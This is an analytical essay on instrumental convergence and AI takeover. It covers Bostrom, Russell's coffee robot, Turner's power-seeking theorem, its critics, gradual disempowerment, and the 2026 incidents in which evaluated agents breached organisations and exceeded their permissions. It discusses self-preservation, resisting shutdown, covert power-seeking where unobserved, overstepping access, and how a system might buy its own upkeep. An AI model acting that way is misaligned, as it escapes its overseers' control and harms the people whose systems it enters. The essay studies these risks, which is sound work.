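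Bostrom disliked the word "drive". He pointed out that nobody has a drive to fill in a tax return, but most people do so to avoid trouble that would get in the way of other things they want. This is a good reply to Zador and LeCun, because a machine that resisted being switched off for the same kind of reason would not need an instinct to do so. Bostrom also allowed for systems with no clear counterpart to human beliefs and desires, so he does not need to refute Searle.

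He put limits on the thesis that popular versions often leave out. Self-preservation helps only with goals that extend into the future, and an agent that can copy itself may not care about any particular copy. An agent may find it wasteful to pursue resources if it has no easy way to gather or use them. The thesis is also harder to apply when the agent has equally powerful rivals. But a modest goal can still be unsafe. A machine that has to make exactly 32 paperclips could keep acquiring equipment to check its count, provided that checking had no downside for it and it had nothing better to do.

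In *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a critic at Responsible Intelligent Systems, a research project on machine responsibility, objected that the chess robot makes no sense. The critic argued that a program's goals have meaning only within the set of possibilities that people gave it to search. A chess program searches through chess moves, so more computing power would not let it find an action like stopping a man from reaching the plug.

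This is correct about chess programs, but they do not choose among actions in the world. Omohundro's argument covers machines that do, such as his robot. Companies now sell language-model agents that can run commands, send messages and edit files, so some of the actions available to these agents affect the computers they run on.

Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t* suggests that the argument relies on an ambiguity in the word "goal". An animal's goals all trace back to the spread of its genes, which has given it many flexible aims that support one another. A machine may have a goal only in the weaker sense that it is carrying out a task. The distinction matters for a system that answers a question and stops, since nothing that happens afterwards affects how well it answered. It matters less as tasks get longer, because a system cannot run a business for a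 year if somebody deletes it before the year ends.

One of the goals Bostrom lists, preserving one's own goals, has been challenged separately. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author, argues that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Someone who drops a goal no longer has it, so she is not failing to take the means to any goal she has. This may well be right about what rationality requires, but Omohundro was predicting what a machine would do. His book-loving machine still counts burnt books as a loss when somebody offers to change it.

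### The coffee robot

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* is a record of the public online argument that followed from Zador and LeCun's article. In it, Stuart Russell, the textbook author, described a simple model in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off on the way, and the robot has a button that disables the person. However small the chance of being switched off, the robot's best plan includes pressing the button. Russell stressed that nobody had given the robot any hatred, ambition or survival instinct.

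Zador replied that the argument depends mostly on the button, because real people fight back and attacking them is risky. If the chance of being switched off is 1%, a robot that leaves the person alone will deliver the coffee 99% of the time. A robot that presses a perfectly safe button will deliver it every time, so pressing is better. But if pressing the button goes wrong in 2% of cases and ends the errand, the robot delivers only 98% of the time and should leave the person alone. Russell is right that a robot needs no instinct to have a reason to press, though Zador is also right that the reason can be too weak to matter. The 2% risk shrinks as a machine gets better at acting without being caught or stopped.

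LeCun also replied that once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no further reason to stay switched on. He said its designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a powerful machine an open-ended goal with no safeguards, which would be like building a car without brakes. He added that they could correct its goal whenever it misbehaved, and that this is much easier than correcting a person. He said Facebook had already stopped maximising clicks.

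Russell took the Facebook case as proof of his own point, because a company full of clever people had put the wrong goal into a system used by billions. Both men can fairly claim the example, since the goal was wrong and the company changed it. The change matters more to the question of domination, but Facebook made it only after the system had been running at full scale, and a machine able to resist correction might prevent such a change.

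Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who moderated the exchange, thought the central question was whether people can give machines the right goals. He suggested that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success but Russell would not.

### The theorem of Turner and colleagues

Alexander Turner and colleagues expressed part of the argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), they define a situation's power as its average value across a wide range of goals, and prove that, in many environments, the best plan for a randomly chosen goal tends to lead towards situations with more power.

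For example, a machine might be able either to let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or to stay on, which lets it choose among three others. If the values of the four outcomes are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, such as the uniform distribution between 0 and 1, ties have zero probability and each outcome is equally likely to have the highest value. Staying on gives access to three of the four outcomes, so it is the best choice three times in four.

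The theorem does not really need the random draws. Any four different values, say 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and 6 of these give "off" the highest value. For each of those 6, swapping the value of "off" with that of each other outcome in turn gives three new assignments in which staying on is best. So goals that favour staying on outnumber the rest by three to one, whatever the four values are. If a machine that stays on has a thousand outcomes available, they outnumber the rest by a thousand to one.

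The definition of power fits this pattern. If each outcome's value is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, being off is worth 0.5 on average. Staying on is worth 0.75 on average, because the machine can choose the best of three outcomes. The calculation does not involve consciousness or an urge.

The calculation also ignores what the machine loses by resisting shutdown. Suppose resisting lowers the value of its outcome by 0.5, half the distance between the worst possible outcome and the best. Staying on is then better in only about 27% of cases. Even if surviving gives a machine more options, it may do better for most goals by letting people turn it off.

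Turner has been careful about what such results mean. Writing as TurnTrout in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, he complained that nobody in the 2019 exchange had seen that they should be debating how *probable* it is that seeking power is the best plan, or that a machine will learn to seek power.

### Gallow and Thorstad's objections

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tests Bostrom's thesis on the generous assumption that a machine's desires are a random selection. He finds that rationality would then bias the machine towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires, or give it more choices later. He does not find a general bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as gathering resources, and thinks the biases he does find only weakly support Bostrom's fear of catastrophe.

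The bias against chance is easy to reproduce. A machine can choose outcome A for certain, outcome B for certain, or a coin toss between C and D. If the four values are random numbers between 0 and 1, the coin toss is the best option about 29% of the time and each certain outcome about 35%. The coin toss wins less often because its value is the average of C and D, which tends to be middling. The bias is real but too small to justify predicting a war.

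In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, David Thorstad distinguishes two claims in Bostrom's thesis. The first is that certain things would make an agent's goal easier to achieve. The second is that many agents are likely to pursue those things. Bostrom says the first implies the second, but Thorstad disputes this. A violinist would find many of her goals easier to achieve with a hundred million dollars, but she does not spend thirty years in finance to get it, because that would set her music back more than the money would help it.

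Predicting that machines will take over requires a still stronger claim, that many machines would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish this claim. The case of the four outcomes supports his view, because it shows that staying on is usually best, but a machine that stays on might just finish its work. In a paper on the philosophy of AI, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about nation-states, which commonly seek power without trying to destroy every competitor.

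A more basic difficulty is that nobody draws a machine's goals at random. Engineers train machines and can reward them for stopping when told to. A trained robot that gives "off" a value of 1 whenever its owner reaches for the switch, and everything else a value of 0, will never resist, so the figure of three times in four would be wrong for it.

But training could also make the number worse. If a company rewards a machine only for profit, and being off earns nothing while every alternative earns something, staying on is always best. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* warns that if seeking power often brings results that people reward, training that punishes bad behaviour may teach a system to seek power discreetly, or where nobody is watching closely. The theorem therefore does not predict what trained systems will do, and its critics have not shown that those systems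 will be safe, so answering the question requires examining particular systems.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends a narrower version of the thesis. It accepts that power is not useful for every goal in every situation, but argues that convergence is more likely to predict behaviour where an agent could get absolute or nearly absolute power. This is plausible. The violinist turns down a career in finance because it would take up her life, but a machine that could gain control of everything quickly and safely would not face that trade-off. If the paper is right, the argument gets stronger as machines become more capable relative to the people around them, so evidence that today's machines do not seek power is a poor guide to how more capable ones would behave.

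### Losing influence without an opponent

All these arguments concern a machine that works against people. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control even if no machine ever works against them. In their account, economies and governments serve ordinary people as well as they do partly because of voting and law, and partly because people can make demands on institutions that need them. Companies have needed workers and customers, and governments have needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers.

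If AI can do people's work more cheaply, each institution has a reason to use it and will then need people a little less. If wages collapse, a government that got most of its money from taxing them might tax a few AI companies instead. It would then lose little revenue by neglecting everyone else, much as some governments with large oil revenues can ignore their citizens. The effects also spread between institutions. Companies that no longer need workers may pay for political campaigns, and a government that no longer needs workers may be slower to protect them. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be permanent. Marx had argued that products come to govern their producers, but he expected that production would still need workers and that this would remain their one advantage.

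Some critics answer that this underrates what obedient machines could do for people. If everyone had a faithful AI adviser, it could warn them that they were losing influence and help them organise with others. Such advisers would help, but part of the problem is that those who hold back lose out to competitors, and good advice does not change that. A company whose adviser correctly explains where automation is leading may still have to automate or close.

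Another reply is that people can keep power without being useful. Pensioners do no paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote and own property. On this view, a population living on dividends and taxes could remain in charge indefinitely. The example is encouraging, but pensioners live among working people who expect to retire and who staff the courts and police that protect everyone's property. No known society has had almost its whole population in the pensioners' position.

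A third reply is that somebody would still own the machines, so humanity would not have lost power, and a few people would have gained it. That might happen, and it would be bad enough, but the owners face the same pressure. An owner who insists on making her own decisions will lose to one who lets the software decide, and in time owners may end up approving plans they do not understand. Russell noticed a mild form of this in 2019 when he said that a system inside a company built to maximise profit cannot be switched off, meaning that the company would not allow it even though the switch worked.

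This would be domination in the sense used here only if people could not take their power back. They might still be able to do so by acting together, but that would go against the short-term interests of nearly everyone involved.

### The incident of July 2026 and the pauses

According to reports that OpenAI and the independent evaluator METR published in August 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the AI company Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. METR judged that the agents had mainly been trying to understand how the evaluation scored them. If so, they had an instrumental goal in the ordinary sense, which would have required neither Searle's malicious motive nor the urge that Zador and LeCun discuss.

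The week's delay recalls Wiener's warning to Samuel's generation that people may understand a machine too late to stop it, although in this case they were in time to stop what came next. OpenAI moved to contain the agents, and Axios reported on 18 August that the company had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, which had disclosed in July that its own models had breached three organisations during evaluations, paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

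In September, after another agent got past its restrictions, OpenAI said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. The Associated Press reported that training would resume only when the company was confident in additional safeguards. On 28 September, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI was also shelving the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions in internal tests.

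These events are evidence that a machine can do harm its makers did not intend. The agents entered systems they were not authorised to use, but this was not domination, because they gained no lasting power over anybody and the makers were able to stop the training and withhold a product, at considerable cost.

Still, the makers chose to switch off their own systems, which ran on computers they controlled and which most of the public had not yet come to rely on. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies signed an accord with the White House on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company that is able to stop a system may still decide not to.

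### Chips, electricity, repair and copying

In 2019, LeCun gave another reason not to worry. He said that even a superintelligent machine has a physical size and physical needs that leave it open to attack, just as a virus can kill a person who is infinitely cleverer than the virus. His point concerns dependence on upkeep, and present AI systems depend on it heavily.

The most advanced chips come mostly from factories in Taiwan, which rely on machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, knows how to build. Those machines need parts from hundreds of other firms. No AI system could keep that industry going without people, and chips wear out or become obsolete within years. Electricity is a more immediate need. A data centre can run on its own generators for a limited time, but then somebody has to deliver fuel.

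Repair is partly automatic. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 processors. That is roughly one every three hours, and most were due to faulty hardware. Software dealt with nearly all of them by restarting the work, and engineers had to do significant work by hand only three times. But technicians still have to replace burnt-out processors themselves, and if they stopped, the machines would fail a few at a time.

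Machines depend on people least for copying. Čapek's robots could not make more of themselves without the formula, but a trained model is a file, and copying it requires no understanding of how it works. Several companies publish their models' files for anyone to download. They can never recall those copies, so in that narrow sense they have already lost the ability to switch off what they made. Every copy still needs a computer, though, and the people who own and power that computer can switch it off.

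Whoever keeps the computer running need not know what it is doing. Companies rent computing to anyone who pays, including customers they never meet. A system with access to money could therefore buy its upkeep, as most organisations do. It would still depend on people in general, but not on its makers or on anyone who had decided to help it.

Human rulers have always depended on the people they ruled. In the sixteenth century the French writer Étienne de La Boétie argued that a tyrant has no power except what his subjects give him, and that they would be free as soon as they stopped serving him. Tyrants who depended completely on their soldiers have still ruled for decades, because although no tyrant could survive if everyone refused at once, a soldier who refuses alone gets shot, and the others know it. Butler saw that people might serve machines in the same way merely because they found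 it profitable.

A system that relies on people can still rule them, though its reliance gives them a chance to refuse. The makers who paused their models in 2026 had noticed the problem late, but they could bear the consequences, since few people needed those models and nobody else could keep them running. A pause would be much harder to bear if hospitals, banks and power grids could not operate without the model, since the people who switched it off would be among the first to suffer.
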